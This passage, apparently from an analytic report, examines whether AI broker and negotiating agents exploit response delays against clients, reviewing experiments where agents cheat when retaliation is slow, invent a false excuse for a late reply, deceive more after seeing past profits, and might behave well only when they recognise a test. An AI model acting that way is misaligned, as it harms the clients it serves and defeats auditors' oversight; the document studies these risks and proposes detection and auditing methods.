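Ethereum's practices are also unusually easy to measure. Anyone can read the transactions in a block, compare them with outside prices and record when the block arrived. Mazorra and colleagues could estimate the value of an option that builders did not yet have. Advertising was much harder to study from outside. Publishers knew enough about First Look to invent header bidding, but they couldn't see every bid on AdX or the reasons for its rules. The government had to sue to establish the facts, and Google says Last Look ended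 years before the ruling.

AI agents will usually negotiate in private. If an importer's agent bargains with an exporter's agent through a broker, no public record shows when the exporter made its offer or how long the broker withheld it, and the broker may have the only complete record.

Free-form language also gives an agent more ways to keep a deal open. A builder that misses the deadline for delivering its data leaves an obvious gap in the chain. An agent can ask for another document, raise a question about delivery or write that it is "just checking with the supplier", and any of these may be sincere. Because it can give a different reason each time, its delays may not form the kind of pattern that exposed slow refusals in currency trading.

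An agent can also give away the last look in conversation, even if the market wasn't designed to offer one. If the importer's agent mentions that it already has a quote of $1,000,050, the next seller needs to offer only $1,000,049, even if it would have gone down to $999,900. An agent may be able to learn the price to beat just by asking, whereas AdX needed control of the publisher's ad server to learn it.

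## Do AI agents exploit delay without being told to?

The operator of an AI broker could tell it to hold back the exporter's offer or to refuse trades after the price has moved. But the broker might also find these tactics by itself if the operator only asked it to make money. In that case, nobody would have decided to exploit the clients or would know to look for it.

Researchers usually tell the agents they study to do as well as they can, for themselves or for a principal, without saying how. An agent that exploits a delay under those instructions has found the tactic unaided, but it is still doing what it was asked to do. The results are therefore better evidence about whether agents notice timing advantages than about whether they would use one against a client they had a duty to serve.

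### When punishment arrives late

The most direct evidence comes from *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), in which pairs of language-model agents played a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The agents could switch between cooperating and cheating every second for a minute, rather than choosing once as in the usual version. Each agent scored 3 points per step when both cooperated and 1 when both cheated. An agent that cheated while the other cooperated scored 5.

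Each switch took effect after a fixed delay of 0 to 20 seconds, and the other agent learned of it only then. If the delay is five seconds and one agent starts to cheat, the other sees this as soon as it takes effect and decides to retaliate, but the retaliation takes another five seconds to arrive. During those five seconds the cheating agent scores 5 points a second instead of 3, a gain of 10 points. With a delay of 20 seconds it would gain 40. The cheating agent doesn't need to be fast, because its gain comes from the delay in the other agent's response.

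The agents ran on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told them how long the delay was and asked them to maximise their own reward, but did not suggest using the delay. They ran ten games at each setting and measured what happened in the last 20 seconds of each.

With both models, agents cooperated most when there was no delay. Cooperation fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds and partly recovered at 15 and 20. One-sided cheating rose sharply and then partly fell back over the same delays, while mutual cheating hardly changed.

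The fall in cooperation is expected given the points, but the recovery is odd because a longer delay makes cheating more profitable. Nishimoto and colleagues explain the recovery by how these agents retaliated. The agents mostly copied each other's last move and tended to return to cooperating soon after cheating. Retaliation therefore often hit an agent that was cooperating again, which gave that agent a reason to retaliate in turn. With a five-second delay, the agents can make a dozen of these moves and countermoves in a minute, but with a 20-second delay they can make only three, so the game ends before the cycle of retaliation develops.

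A simple simulated player reproduces most of this pattern. It copies its opponent 80% or 90% of the time and otherwise cheats with a probability that rises with the delay. In the versions the researchers tried, that probability reaches 100% at a delay of five or ten seconds and stops rising, which may help produce the recovery.

The agents' short memories may also have contributed to the recovery. They could see only the last 15 seconds of the game, so with a 20-second delay, the cheating that provoked a retaliation was no longer in the record when the retaliation arrived. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the simple player shows the same recovery without this limit. Either way, the recovery depends on features of a one-minute game, so it gives no reason to think that a broker is safer to deal with when it takes an hour.

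It is also unclear whether the agents exploited the delay on purpose. In one game with a five-second delay, an agent wrote of its opponent, "They didn't retaliate against my defection", took this as a sign of patience and cheated. Nishimoto and colleagues think the agent noticed that retaliation was late or absent and took advantage. But the retaliation may still have been on its way, and although the agent knew about the delay, it attributed the lack of response to its opponent's character.

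An AI broker could make the same mistake with the exporter, reasoning that a client who hasn't complained about waiting doesn't mind. The exporter would lose as much as if the broker had planned it, but the remedy would be different. Reminding a confused agent that replies take time might solve the problem, but it would help an agent that was looking for an advantage.

The study is small, and its setting is very different from a brokerage. The researchers gave both agents the same highly agreeable, careless and anxious personality, and their explanation of the recovery depends on the agreeableness. Both agents had the same delay, so neither had a speed advantage. There was no intermediary, and neither agent could choose to make the other wait. The experiment therefore tests whether agents cheat more when punishment is slow, and with these two models they did. Nishimoto and colleagues cite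 a similar result in people, a 2012 experiment by Friedman and Oprea in which participants cooperated more when they could react to each other faster.

### Buyers that take the first offer

Agents can also reward other people's speed. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents shop for customers and other agents sell for businesses. The customers want either a Mexican meal or a contractor's services. A customer's agent searches a catalogue, messages some businesses, receives priced proposals and pays for one of them.

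Each customer needs one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. The benefit to the customer is

U = V·F − P

where P is the price, V is twice the average price of what the customer wants, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the right meal costs $20 on average, a customer who gets it for $18 is $22 better off. A customer who pays $18 for a meal without the parking is $18 worse off. An agent that cares about its customer should therefore check the details and compare prices.

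The agents mostly didn't compare proposals. Every model strongly favoured the first to arrive, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third almost never won. In some settings GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference, choosing the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The figure compares how often first and third proposals won, so a 30-fold advantage could mean that first proposals won 90% of the time and third proposals 3%. It doesn't mean that a buyer's agent would accept an offer ten times worse to get it sooner. In a related test of the order of search results, the three businesses were identical. If the proposals were identical too, an agent lost nothing by taking the first one, and the ratio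 shows only that agents choose between similar offers by arrival time.

Other results from the same market suggest that the habit leaves customers worse off. When the researchers gave agents 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early proposal from one of them. They didn't isolate that cause, and the longer lists may also have confused the agents in other ways.

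Suppose three suppliers can each fill the gearbox buyer's order, and each one's price is equally likely to be anything from $95,000 to $105,000. A buyer that takes the first quote pays $100,000 on average, rather than the $97,500 it would pay by waiting for all three and taking the cheapest. If one supplier learns that it always answers first, it can charge this buyer $105,000 every time.

This gives suppliers a reason to spend money on replying faster, as the London trading firms did. It also gives an intermediary that collects the suppliers' quotes an easy way to profit, because it decides which quote the buyer's agent sees first. It could send the quote that pays it the largest commission and forward the other two a few seconds later. The buyer would still receive all three quotes, and the intermediary would not need to refuse a trade or lie.

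The bias may be fairly easy to reduce. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about equally among the three identical businesses when these appeared together in a list, so these stronger models seem to show the bias mainly when proposals arrive one after another. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the last business on the list 57% to 67% of the time. A buyer could tell its agent to open no quotes until noon and then look at them all together. Bansal and colleagues didn't test that, and suppliers would have to keep their quotes open while the buyer waits.

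These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be more patient. The marketplace software is open source, so repeating the test with current models would take little work.

### Better prices without faster replies

Agents could not gain an advantage by replying quickly in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), because the software chose at random which agent acted next. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent got a budget of $100 and traded with the others in a chat channel. Nobody could intervene once trading started. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods afterward.

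The company ran three other versions of the market, whose deals did not count. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

The stronger model got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, against $18.63 when both sides used Opus. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals. The agents chose whom to trade with, so some of the price difference may have come from finding better deals rather than from bargaining.

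The people who did worse didn't notice. Participants rated deals by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had an Opus agent in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results when the survey showed them both sets. If people can't spot a difference of about a fifth of the typical price when shown the results, they are unlikely to notice that their broker answered a little late.

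Taking speed out of the market clearly didn't make it equal, and it didn't remove timing entirely. An agent that has to wait for its turn can still turn down an offer and hope for a better one. In one version of the market, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. In another, a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35. The Opus agent's better result may have come from patience or just from a higher asking price. The prices and deal counts that Anthropic reported don't distinguish between the two.

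In one conversation from the experiment, two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One agent apologised for a slow reply by writing that "life got busy with moving into my new place", which was untrue because the agent is software. Anthropic suspects that it was playing the part of a person chatting online, and it had nothing to gain from the excuse. Still, it invented a reason for a delay without being told to, whereas managers at Barclays had to tell employees to blame refusals on latency.

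Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel in which employees in six offices each gave away a book and their agents bargained over who got which one. The company then reran every trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. *Project Deal* also suggests that instructions have little effect. People who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their goods for about $6 more, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set, and they paid no less for what they bought.

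An operator might therefore find it hard to change how an agent bargains by rewriting its instructions, but I would be careful about extending this to delay.

Those instructions concerned an agent's manner, whereas Erlei and Meub changed their sellers' goals. Sellers told to care about fairness nearly stopped cheating in single encounters.

*Project Swap* also suggests a limit on the broker's tactic of waiting until a client is desperate, since the broker has to know how desperate the client is. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about the people they represented. But a payment deadline is a much simpler fact than a taste in books, and the client will often have stated it.

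### Losing track of the time

An agent that plans to profit from a delay must track time, and some models do this badly. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four, five or six minutes. The agents had to settle several points, such as salary, bonus and holidays, and some combinations suited both sides better than others. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute.

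One group of agents learned the time limit at the start. The other also learned, with each message, how many seconds were left. When the agents ran on GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model that then powered ChatGPT, those without the countdown reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%), and those with it in 97 of 300 (32%). Both groups made similar offers. The countdown mainly affected whether agents accepted an offer, raising the odds of acceptance more than sixfold.

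The agents were capable of negotiating. When the researchers replaced the clock with a limit of five messages in total, 99% of negotiations ended in a deal. An average message took about 37 seconds, so the agents had time for roughly six even under the four-minute limit, but they didn't act as though time was running out.

Urgent wording sometimes worked better than a countdown. Repeating the original deadline didn't reliably help, and asking agents to estimate the remaining time helped some models and hurt others.

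An agent like this would struggle to plan a delay, but it would also be easy to exploit. If the importer's agent has no clock, the broker can influence when it accepts by telling it how much time is left. The experiment used an accurate countdown, so it didn't test the effect of a false one. Liu found that false deadlines made almost no difference to how faithfully agents served their principals, but an agent can respect all its principal's limits and still accept too soon.

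*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) provides similar evidence about planning. Three agents each received private information about a yes-or-no question. They then took turns, in a fixed order, trading a contract that paid 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. The markets lasted three, six or nine rounds. In some of them the agents could post public comments, and they could also write private notes for later use.

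A trader with useful information has a reason to keep it quiet until its last trade, because once others know, the price moves and the profit is gone. The agents did seem to hold back. In 99% of markets, their public comments were, on average, shorter than their private reasoning and differed from it in content. This is weak evidence by itself, since most people's notes are also longer than their announcements. Galanis also had a model judge how much each comment gave away, and the agents revealed little in the opening rounds.

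The agents became more open in rounds three, six and nine. Galanis concludes that they were following a pattern and not planning ahead. Planning could have explained the timing, because a market could end in any of those rounds and a secret is worth nothing after the last trade. But the agents also opened up in rounds three and six of markets that they knew would last nine rounds, which gave their information away too early. They also didn't become more open on their own last turn, when honesty would have done them no harm. Telling them to think about future rounds made no difference.

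A separate group of agents received a summary of what had worked in earlier markets. They withheld more information and deceived each other more often, although nobody had told them to deceive anyone. An AI broker that regularly saw which of its decisions had made money might change in the same way.

An agent may fail to exploit delay because it can't keep time or plan several steps ahead, but neither weakness protects clients much. Adding a countdown to the text changed how GPT-5.1 behaved, and any operator could add one. Newer models may not need a countdown. Refusing a trade after the price has moved takes no planning.

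### An experiment with a broker in the middle

These experiments provide evidence that some agents exploit a slow reply when told to maximise their own reward, and that buyers' agents can give business to whoever answers first. They provide much less evidence about whether an agent would make a client wait on purpose, because the agents traded for themselves or for one person each, and none could hold a client to a deal while keeping its own decision open.

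According to Galanis, the US trading platform Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. It would be worth testing directly whether AI agents exploit delay without being told to, and an experiment could use the importer's trade with very few changes.

An AI broker would receive a series of requests to buy $1 million worth of euros at its quoted price, with the half-spread of 0.35 basis points used earlier. After each request, the market price would move for ten seconds, and the broker would then see the new price and confirm or refuse the trade. Because the price would move at random, clients would know nothing that the broker didn't, so the broker could not justify a refusal as protection from better-informed traders.

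The broker would receive each request twice, in separate sessions. The price would move against the broker in one session and by the same amount in its favour in the other. A broker that ignored the price move would refuse about equally often in both, so the gap between the refusal rates would measure how far it was using its last look for profit.

The option formula provides a scale for the results. A broker that always confirms would earn $35 per request on average. One that refused every losing trade would refuse 37% of requests and earn $63. If E is what the broker actually earns over a representative set of price moves, then

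(E − 35)/28

is the share of the option's value that it has taken. A broker that earned $42 per request would score 25%.

The researchers could then change one condition at a time.

| Condition | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The operator asks the broker to maximise profit, to serve the client, or only to handle the requests | Whether the broker needs a profit goal to refuse unfairly, and whether a duty to the client stops it |
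| The broker waits ten seconds, or chooses any wait up to an hour | Whether it creates delay or only uses the delay it is given |
| The broker sees the new price, or decides without it | How many refusals have nothing to do with the price |
| Some clients have a record of sniping | Whether the broker can protect itself without refusing ordinary clients |
| Refused clients leave, or a new client arrives each time | Whether the fear of losing business restrains it |

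How long the broker chooses to wait would probably be the most informative. The right to refuse gains value as the wait grows, so a broker that understood its position and cared only about profit would wait as long as it could. The experiment should use a simulated clock, as Sehgal and colleagues did, so that slower models don't get more time to watch the price. It should also show the broker the time, because otherwise a broker that keeps time poorly could be mistaken for an honest one.

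The broker should have to give each refused client a reason. The researchers would know what the broker had seen, so they could count how often it blamed a technical fault that hadn't happened. The apology about moving house suggests that some false excuses might not be part of a plan, but they would still mislead the client.

Ten requests per condition would be too few. A broker that refused 10% of trades after bad price moves would still refuse none of ten 35% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling a 10% refusal rate from a 2% one, the researchers would need about 140 requests for each direction of price move. Software can easily handle that many, so they could repeat the test with many models, which matters if the model makes as much difference as it did in *Project Swap*.

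A similar test would work for a mediator. The exporter cuts its price by $200 just as the importer is about to accept the old price, and the mediator chooses when to tell the importer. Some mediators would earn a flat fee and others a commission on the price. If those on commission delayed the news more often, the commission would be the likely reason.

The results would matter for the disagreement over loyalty. If brokers refused unfairly only when told to maximise profit, intervention should target the operator's instructions. If they did so even when told to serve the client, loyalty training would have to cover timing as well as secrets. Even if they never did so, clients would still have to worry about operators who programmed unfair refusals in ordinary code.

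A broker might behave better in a test than in real use, particularly if it recognised the test. It might also start out honest and change as it learned what was profitable. The agents in the prediction market became more deceptive after reading a summary of earlier results, so the experiment should run long enough for the broker to see its own profits, and researchers should then measure its refusals again.

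## Can a principal detect it from the records?

Researchers who ran that experiment would know every price the broker had seen, but clients usually know much less. The importer sees a quote, an answer and perhaps an apology, while the exporter may learn only that its offer has lapsed. To find out whether the broker profited from timing, they need to know what it did and when.

### Who writes down the time

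Suppose the exporter cuts its price at 8:10, the importer agrees to pay the old price at 8:20, and the broker passes on the cut at 8:25. The importer's own records show a better price that arrived five minutes too late, which looks like bad luck. Detecting the broker's delay requires four timestamps for each offer: when the broker received it, when the broker passed it on, when the other side answered, and when anyone changed or withdrew it.

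The broker's log may contain all four, but the broker sets the clock and could edit the log. The two companies can detect a 15-minute delay without the log if the exporter notes when it sent the new price, the importer notes when the price arrived, and they compare the times. This is hard to arrange because a broker's customers often don't know each other.

An ordinary computer clock is accurate enough to catch a 15-minute delay. Even for much shorter waits, a client timing a dealer's answers reads the same clock at the start and end, so it doesn't matter if that clock is a minute fast. Accuracy matters when different companies record the start and end of a short delay, because the errors of both clocks then affect the result.

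### What regulated firms must keep

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) requires trading venues and the firms that trade on them to keep their clocks close to Coordinated Universal Time. Firms must also document the exact point in their systems where they apply each timestamp. Otherwise a firm could delay a message and timestamp it only when its pricing program opened it, leaving the delay out of the record.

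The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2025) limits the error in high-frequency traders' clocks to 100 microseconds. The limit is one second for voice trading and for requests for quotes that a person has to answer. An AI agent that answered requests for quotes by itself would probably not qualify for the one-second limit, even if it took longer than a person.

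In the US, FINRA requires brokers' clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of the national atomic clock, or within one second for manual orders. The 50 milliseconds include any error in the time provider's clock and any delay in transmission, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-23*. The clocks of two firms that meet the 50-millisecond limit could still differ by a tenth of a second.

US regulators can also follow an order from firm to firm through a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. Clients can't search it, and the authorities have been trimming it to save money. In September 2025, the SEC (2025) granted an exemption that allows records to be linked as late as the fifth day after a trade and options market makers' quotes to be left unlinked. A later amendment provides for deleting data older than three years, according to A-Team Insight's *SEC Approves Cost-Saving Measures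 for the Consolidated Audit Trail*. PolicyRisk lists another SEC order granting relief on reporting responses to requests for quotes. A client would want to see those responses if it suspected its broker of hiding a better price.

These rules don't cover the importer's purchase of euros for immediate delivery. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee recommends that currency dealers keep accurate records of refusals. If a client asks, dealers should be able to say at the time whether a trade failed the price check or the validity check.

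GFXC's *Transaction Cost Analysis (TCA) Data Template* (2021) is a standard form for the data that clients need to judge their costs when dealers use software to split a large order into small ones. It has fields for times to the millisecond and the best market prices at each trade. But the only events it covers are completed trades and changes to the main order, so clients can't learn about refusals even from a fully completed form.

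### Refusals after good and bad moves

Counting refusals, a client's most obvious test, can mislead it in both directions. LMAX Exchange's *TCA and fair execution. The metrics that the FX industry must use* (2017) analysed one customer's orders at seven venues during 2016. LMAX, which offers firm quotes, completed only 92% of the customer's orders that had a price limit, while six dealers with last look completed between 97% and almost 100% of theirs. More than 90% of the failures at LMAX happened because the market had already moved past the customer's limit, without anyone exercising last look.

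A low refusal rate can also hide selective refusals. As Lambert reports, XTX Markets pointed out that a dealer can set a quota of refusals for each client and use it up on the trades that would lose the dealer the most money.

The client learns more by splitting the requests according to what the price did next. For each request, it looks up the market price from an independent source at the time of the request and again after a fixed interval, such as the dealer's usual response time. It then compares how often the dealer refused when the price moved against the dealer with how often it refused when the price moved in the dealer's favour. The interval has to be fixed because otherwise the dealer could choose which price move the client measures by choosing when to answer.

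Suppose a client has made 1,000 requests. The price moved against the dealer after 500 of them, and the dealer refused 40 of those, or 8%. It refused 20 of the other 500, or 4%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between two such rates varies by chance, is

√(p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n))

where p is the overall refusal rate and m and n are the sizes of the two groups. With p at 6% and 500 requests in each group, it comes to 1.5 percentage points. The gap of four points is therefore about 2.7 standard errors. A dealer that ignored the direction of the price would produce a gap this large only about once in 130 tests.

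A small firm might have 60 requests, 30 in each group. At the same rates, it would expect fewer than four refusals in total, and the standard error of the gap would be 6.1 points. The gap would be about 0.65 standard errors, and an honest dealer would produce one at least that large by chance about half the time. A household that buys foreign currency twice a year makes too few requests to detect the gap.

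The table shows how many requests a client needs for an 80% chance of detecting each gap, if it accepts a 5% risk of wrongly suspecting an honest dealer.

| Refused after moves against the dealer | Refused after moves in its favour | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | None | 16 |
| 16% | 4% | 190 |
| 8% | 4% | 1,100 |
| 4.4% | 4% | 79,000 |

Even a small firm could catch the broker in the top row, which takes ten seconds and refuses every losing trade, as in the earlier currency example. A firm with 60 requests a year would need 18 years to catch the broker in the third row, but that broker refuses it only about 1.2 extra times a year, which costs the firm $240 if each refusal costs $200. Across 1,000 such clients, the losses total $240,000 a year, but no single client has much reason to investigate.

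The calculation assumes that the requests are independent. If the 1,000 requests came in 200 bursts of five, and the dealer always accepted or refused a whole burst, the client would effectively have only 200 observations, and the gap would shrink from 2.7 standard errors to about 1.2. Testing many dealers also produces false alarms. If a client tests 20 honest dealers with a 5% error rate, on average one will fail by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm across the 20 tests near 5%, the client should look for gaps of about three standard errors. The dealer in the example, at 2.7, would then pass.

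A clear gap doesn't prove unfairness either, because a dealer that followed the fair rule in Barzykin's model would fail this test badly. It gives rebates after large moves in its favour instead of refusing, so the client should also check whether it ever got a better price than it had accepted. Barzykin notes that most dealers compare the quote with their own price stream. A client that uses outside prices will therefore misclassify some small moves, which usually makes the gap look smaller than it is.

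### How long the answers take

LMAX divides response time into the time the dealer's systems need, occasional slowdowns when those systems are busy, and any wait the dealer adds deliberately. The client sees only the total, but rejected orders can help it separate the parts. One bank in the 2016 data rejected orders that broke a credit or risk limit within 2 to 3 milliseconds, but took at least 81 milliseconds to accept or reject any other order. Since an order could pass through the network and the risk controls in 3 milliseconds, LMAX concluded that the bank was holding orders for about 80 milliseconds.

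On 22 June 2016, the day before the UK voted to leave the EU, the bank's typical response time rose by 30 milliseconds, and it stayed at that level for the rest of the year. LMAX considered the change deliberate because the increase was a round number and came midweek. Firms usually upgrade their systems when markets are closed, and usually to make them faster.

Another dealer most often responded in one millisecond until early November, but from late September it kept up to 23% of orders waiting for more than 100 milliseconds. It was apparently holding some orders and not others. A client can see this only by looking at the whole spread of response times rather than an average.

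Comparing how quickly dealers accept and refuse orders is less reliable than traders tend to assume. In LMAX's data, refusals arrived about as quickly as acceptances or sooner, even from dealers that held every order. Lambert (2023), in *The Last Look…*, found that many dealers on another platform took longer to refuse than to accept, but six of the top 20 were much slower to accept. Lambert suggests that these six dealers' prices may have changed faster than the customer's system could follow, so their computers instantly rejected requests at old prices.

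A client can also compare response times with any limit the venue sets. Some fast dealers have complained that rivals use all the permitted time, according to *Fast LPs accuse rivals of maxing out last look response times*. If many answers arrive just before the limit, the dealer is probably waiting on purpose.

### What happens after a refusal

Markouts can show whether a dealer used or leaked what it learned from a refused request. The client should start measuring at the moment of refusal. If it starts when it made the request, the result will include the price move that caused the refusal, and even a dealer that neither used nor leaked the information will look bad.

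NBIM also estimated how likely the same dealer's next quotes would have been, given market volatility, if the dealer had made no use of the refused order. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee suggests comparing dealers. If the market reacts strongly whenever a client deals with one particular dealer, that dealer may be leaking information, but if many dealers refuse the client, the client's own trading may be moving the price.

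Markouts require even more data than refusal rates. At the volatility used earlier, the euro typically moves 1.08 basis points in ten seconds. Suppose that after refusals it drifts against the client by an average of 0.1 basis points. The client would need about 460 refusals before that drift was two standard errors above zero. If dealers refuse 6% of requests, that takes about 7,700 requests.

The cost of trading again is simpler to measure. LMAX Exchange describes a method that compares the refused price with the price the client gets on its next attempt. If the importer accepts a quote of $1,000,035, is refused, and then pays $1,000,235 elsewhere, the refusal has cost it $200. A dealer that refuses 6% of requests at that average cost adds an average of $12 to each request, so a rival whose firm quotes are $10 worse is still $2 cheaper on average.

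This comparison can't show why the dealer refused, but a client doesn't need to know that just to choose a dealer. The client does need to include the trades it abandoned after a refusal, valuing each at the market price a fixed time after the refusal. Otherwise, a dealer whose refusals made the client abandon its worst trades would look cheap. Euromoney's *XTX puts pressure on ‘last look’ in spot FX* describes an XTX tool for calculating the cost of refusals.

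LMAX and XTX both have a commercial interest in the question. LMAX Exchange concluded that last look cost the customer between $2.25 and $48.86 more per $1 million than its own firm quotes. The range is wide because the result depends on assumptions that LMAX chose. But LMAX published results that hurt its case, such as its low completion rate and the quick refusals. Clients can usefully apply LMAX's methods to their own records.

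### Pooling records and calling in an auditor

Twenty small firms with 60 requests each have 1,200 in total, enough to detect the gap between 8% and 4%. A trade association or consumer group could collect their records, but would have to keep them confidential because they show what each firm is buying and when.

Pooling records across clients can make a dealer's refusals appear to depend on the direction of the price when they don't. Suppose a dealer refuses 20% of one client's requests because that client snipes, and 2% of another's, without looking at the direction of the price in either case. Each client makes 100 requests, and the price moves against the dealer after 90 of the sniper's and 50 of the other client's. In the pooled records, the dealer appears to refuse 13.6% of requests when the price moves against it and 5% when the price moves in its favour. Whoever analyses the records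 should compare refusal rates within each client first and then combine the results.

Pooling also works badly if the dealer mistreats only a few clients. If one client in ten faces refusal rates of 8% in one direction and 4% in the other, while the rest face 4% in both, the pooled rates are those in the bottom row of the table. The group would need 79,000 requests to detect the difference.

Trading platforms already have pooled records, but Lambert writes that some of them say they can't risk angering their dealers. A company that hosts AI brokers and earns a fee on each trade would be in much the same position.

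An independent auditor with access to the dealer's log could avoid most of the statistical analysis. If the dealer uses ordinary software, the auditor can rerun the stated rule on the recorded prices and check whether it gives the same decisions. A single mismatch is enough to justify demanding an explanation. The auditor should also compare the log with some clients' records, in case the dealer has left out requests that make it look bad.

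A language model may give different answers to the same request, so one mismatch proves little. But an auditor can rerun the model's decision many times, which it could never do with a human broker. It can take a real request from the log, reverse the price move, and run the model 100 times on each version. If the model refuses 30 times after a bad move and 5 times after an equally large good one, the direction of the price is affecting its decision. This test requires the operator to keep the exact model, its instructions and every input it received at the time.

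### Why AI brokers are harder to check

The response-time test works in currency trading because computers usually take about the same time to do the same job, but a language model may reason for five seconds about one request and forty about another. If its response times typically vary by 15 seconds, a client would need about 900 acceptances and 900 refusals to detect that the broker had delayed refusals by two seconds.

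Even a clear difference in response times might have an innocent explanation. A request is harder to judge when the price has just moved, so an honest agent may think longer about requests it ends up refusing. The operator's log of what the agent looked up would be better evidence than the total time. If the agent repeatedly checked the market price after the client had committed, and answered only when the price suited it, that would be hard to explain as slow reasoning.

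Explanations are also harder to use as data. LMAX tried to sort refusals by the reason the dealer gave, but the messages weren't standardised and were often ambiguous. An AI broker can write a different plausible paragraph for every client. A client could require a short code for each delay or refusal, such as price, credit, stock or authority, and a fact that someone can check. For example, if the broker blames a supplier for replying late, the supplier's records should show a late reply.

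Some of the broker's tactics can't be detected from the importer's records alone. If the broker never shows the importer the exporter's offer, the importer's records contain no refusal or delay to count. Only someone who can match the exporter's records with the importer's will find the missing offer.

Many deals will also be one-offs. A manufacturer that buys gearboxes once through an AI broker can't calculate a refusal rate, and there may be no market price to measure a markout against. The manufacturer's own impression of the deal won't help much, since people in Anthropic's experiment rarely noticed that a weaker agent had got them worse prices.

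### Test requests, rival agents and signed receipts

An auditor can create cases where it already knows the right answer. Working with a real exporter and a real importer, it could send the broker an offer at 8:00 and a matching request at 8:01. An honest broker should connect them within minutes. If a broker holds back one offer in ten, 29 such tests give a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

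The testers must be willing to complete the trades, because fake orders could mislead other people in the market. Some tests may also break the broker's terms. For that reason, LMAX warns clients against deliberately triggering errors to measure a dealer's speed. The largest weakness of testing an AI broker is that it may recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

A principal could instead give the same task to several agents at once and compare their results. Because all of them face the same market, a price move affects them equally and a slow or selective agent stands out. But if three agents each look for $1 million worth of euros, dealers may think someone wants $3 million worth and raise their prices. The principal might also end up with three binding purchases. And if all the agents run on the same model, they may all be slow or selective in the same way, which would make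 that behavior look normal.

Assigning each order at random to one of two agents avoids the duplicate orders, but market movements again add noise to the comparison. The euro typically moves about 20 basis points in an hour, so the principal would need about 6,500 orders with each agent to detect that one agent's delays cost an extra basis point.

Signed receipts would help with the offers that nobody sees. The exporter's agent could digitally sign each offer, which would stop the broker from altering it unnoticed. Some of the protocols that Mao and colleagues review already produce signed evidence. On Virtuals, agents sign a proof of the terms they agree, and the Machine Payments Protocol issues payment receipts. These records document deals that went ahead, but the importer needs evidence of the offers its broker ignored.

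The exporter could provide that by numbering its offers. If the importer received offers 14 and 16, it would know to ask about 15. But a signature doesn't prove when the exporter signed, so an independent service would have to add the time. Exporters who don't want every potential buyer to know how many offers they have made could send the receipts only to an auditor.

If the auditor is an AI agent, it also needs protection. Mao and colleagues warn that the evaluator agents on Virtuals, which judge whether goods meet the agreed terms, become targets for attack. Receipts also fail if the broker secretly controls the exporter's agent, because the broker can then sign and number whatever offers it likes.

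## Terms and protocols that bind an agent to its offer

Principals who would struggle to detect unfair timing can instead agree to terms that leave less room for it. The deal between the exporter and the importer, which would earn an honest AI broker $35, illustrates the effect of different terms.

### Firm offers that expire soon

If the broker's quote to the importer is firm for ten seconds, the broker can no longer refuse the trade after the price has moved. The importer holds an option worth $28 by the earlier figures, and the broker will want to charge for it or pass the risk on. The broker can pass the risk on most easily by getting a firm offer from the exporter that lasts at least as long as its own quote. The exporter then carries the risk, and the broker earns its $35 however the euro moves.

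The exporter should therefore limit its offer to, say, one minute, which by the earlier figures costs it $105 instead of $814. But the broker can keep asking it to renew. Suppose the exporter makes sixty one-minute offers in a row and resets its price to the market each time. The broker needs only one of them to turn out in its favor. If it could choose the best of the sixty in hindsight, it would gain about $610. A broker that has to decide as it goes would gain somewhat less. The exporter therefore loses most of what the short expiry saved, unless it limits renewals or charges for each one.

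If the exporter signs an offer that states its expiry time, and the importer can see the signed offer, the broker can't invent a deadline. But the broker can still hide the offer, or delay quoting until the afternoon, because a firm quote binds the broker only once it has been made.

### A price band with an immediate answer

A broker that worries about stale quotes may prefer a price band, which is symmetric rejection with no waiting period. For example, its software could check the price when the importer's request arrives and refuse only if it has moved by more than one basis point in either direction. This removes nearly all the profit the broker could make by watching the price after the importer has committed.

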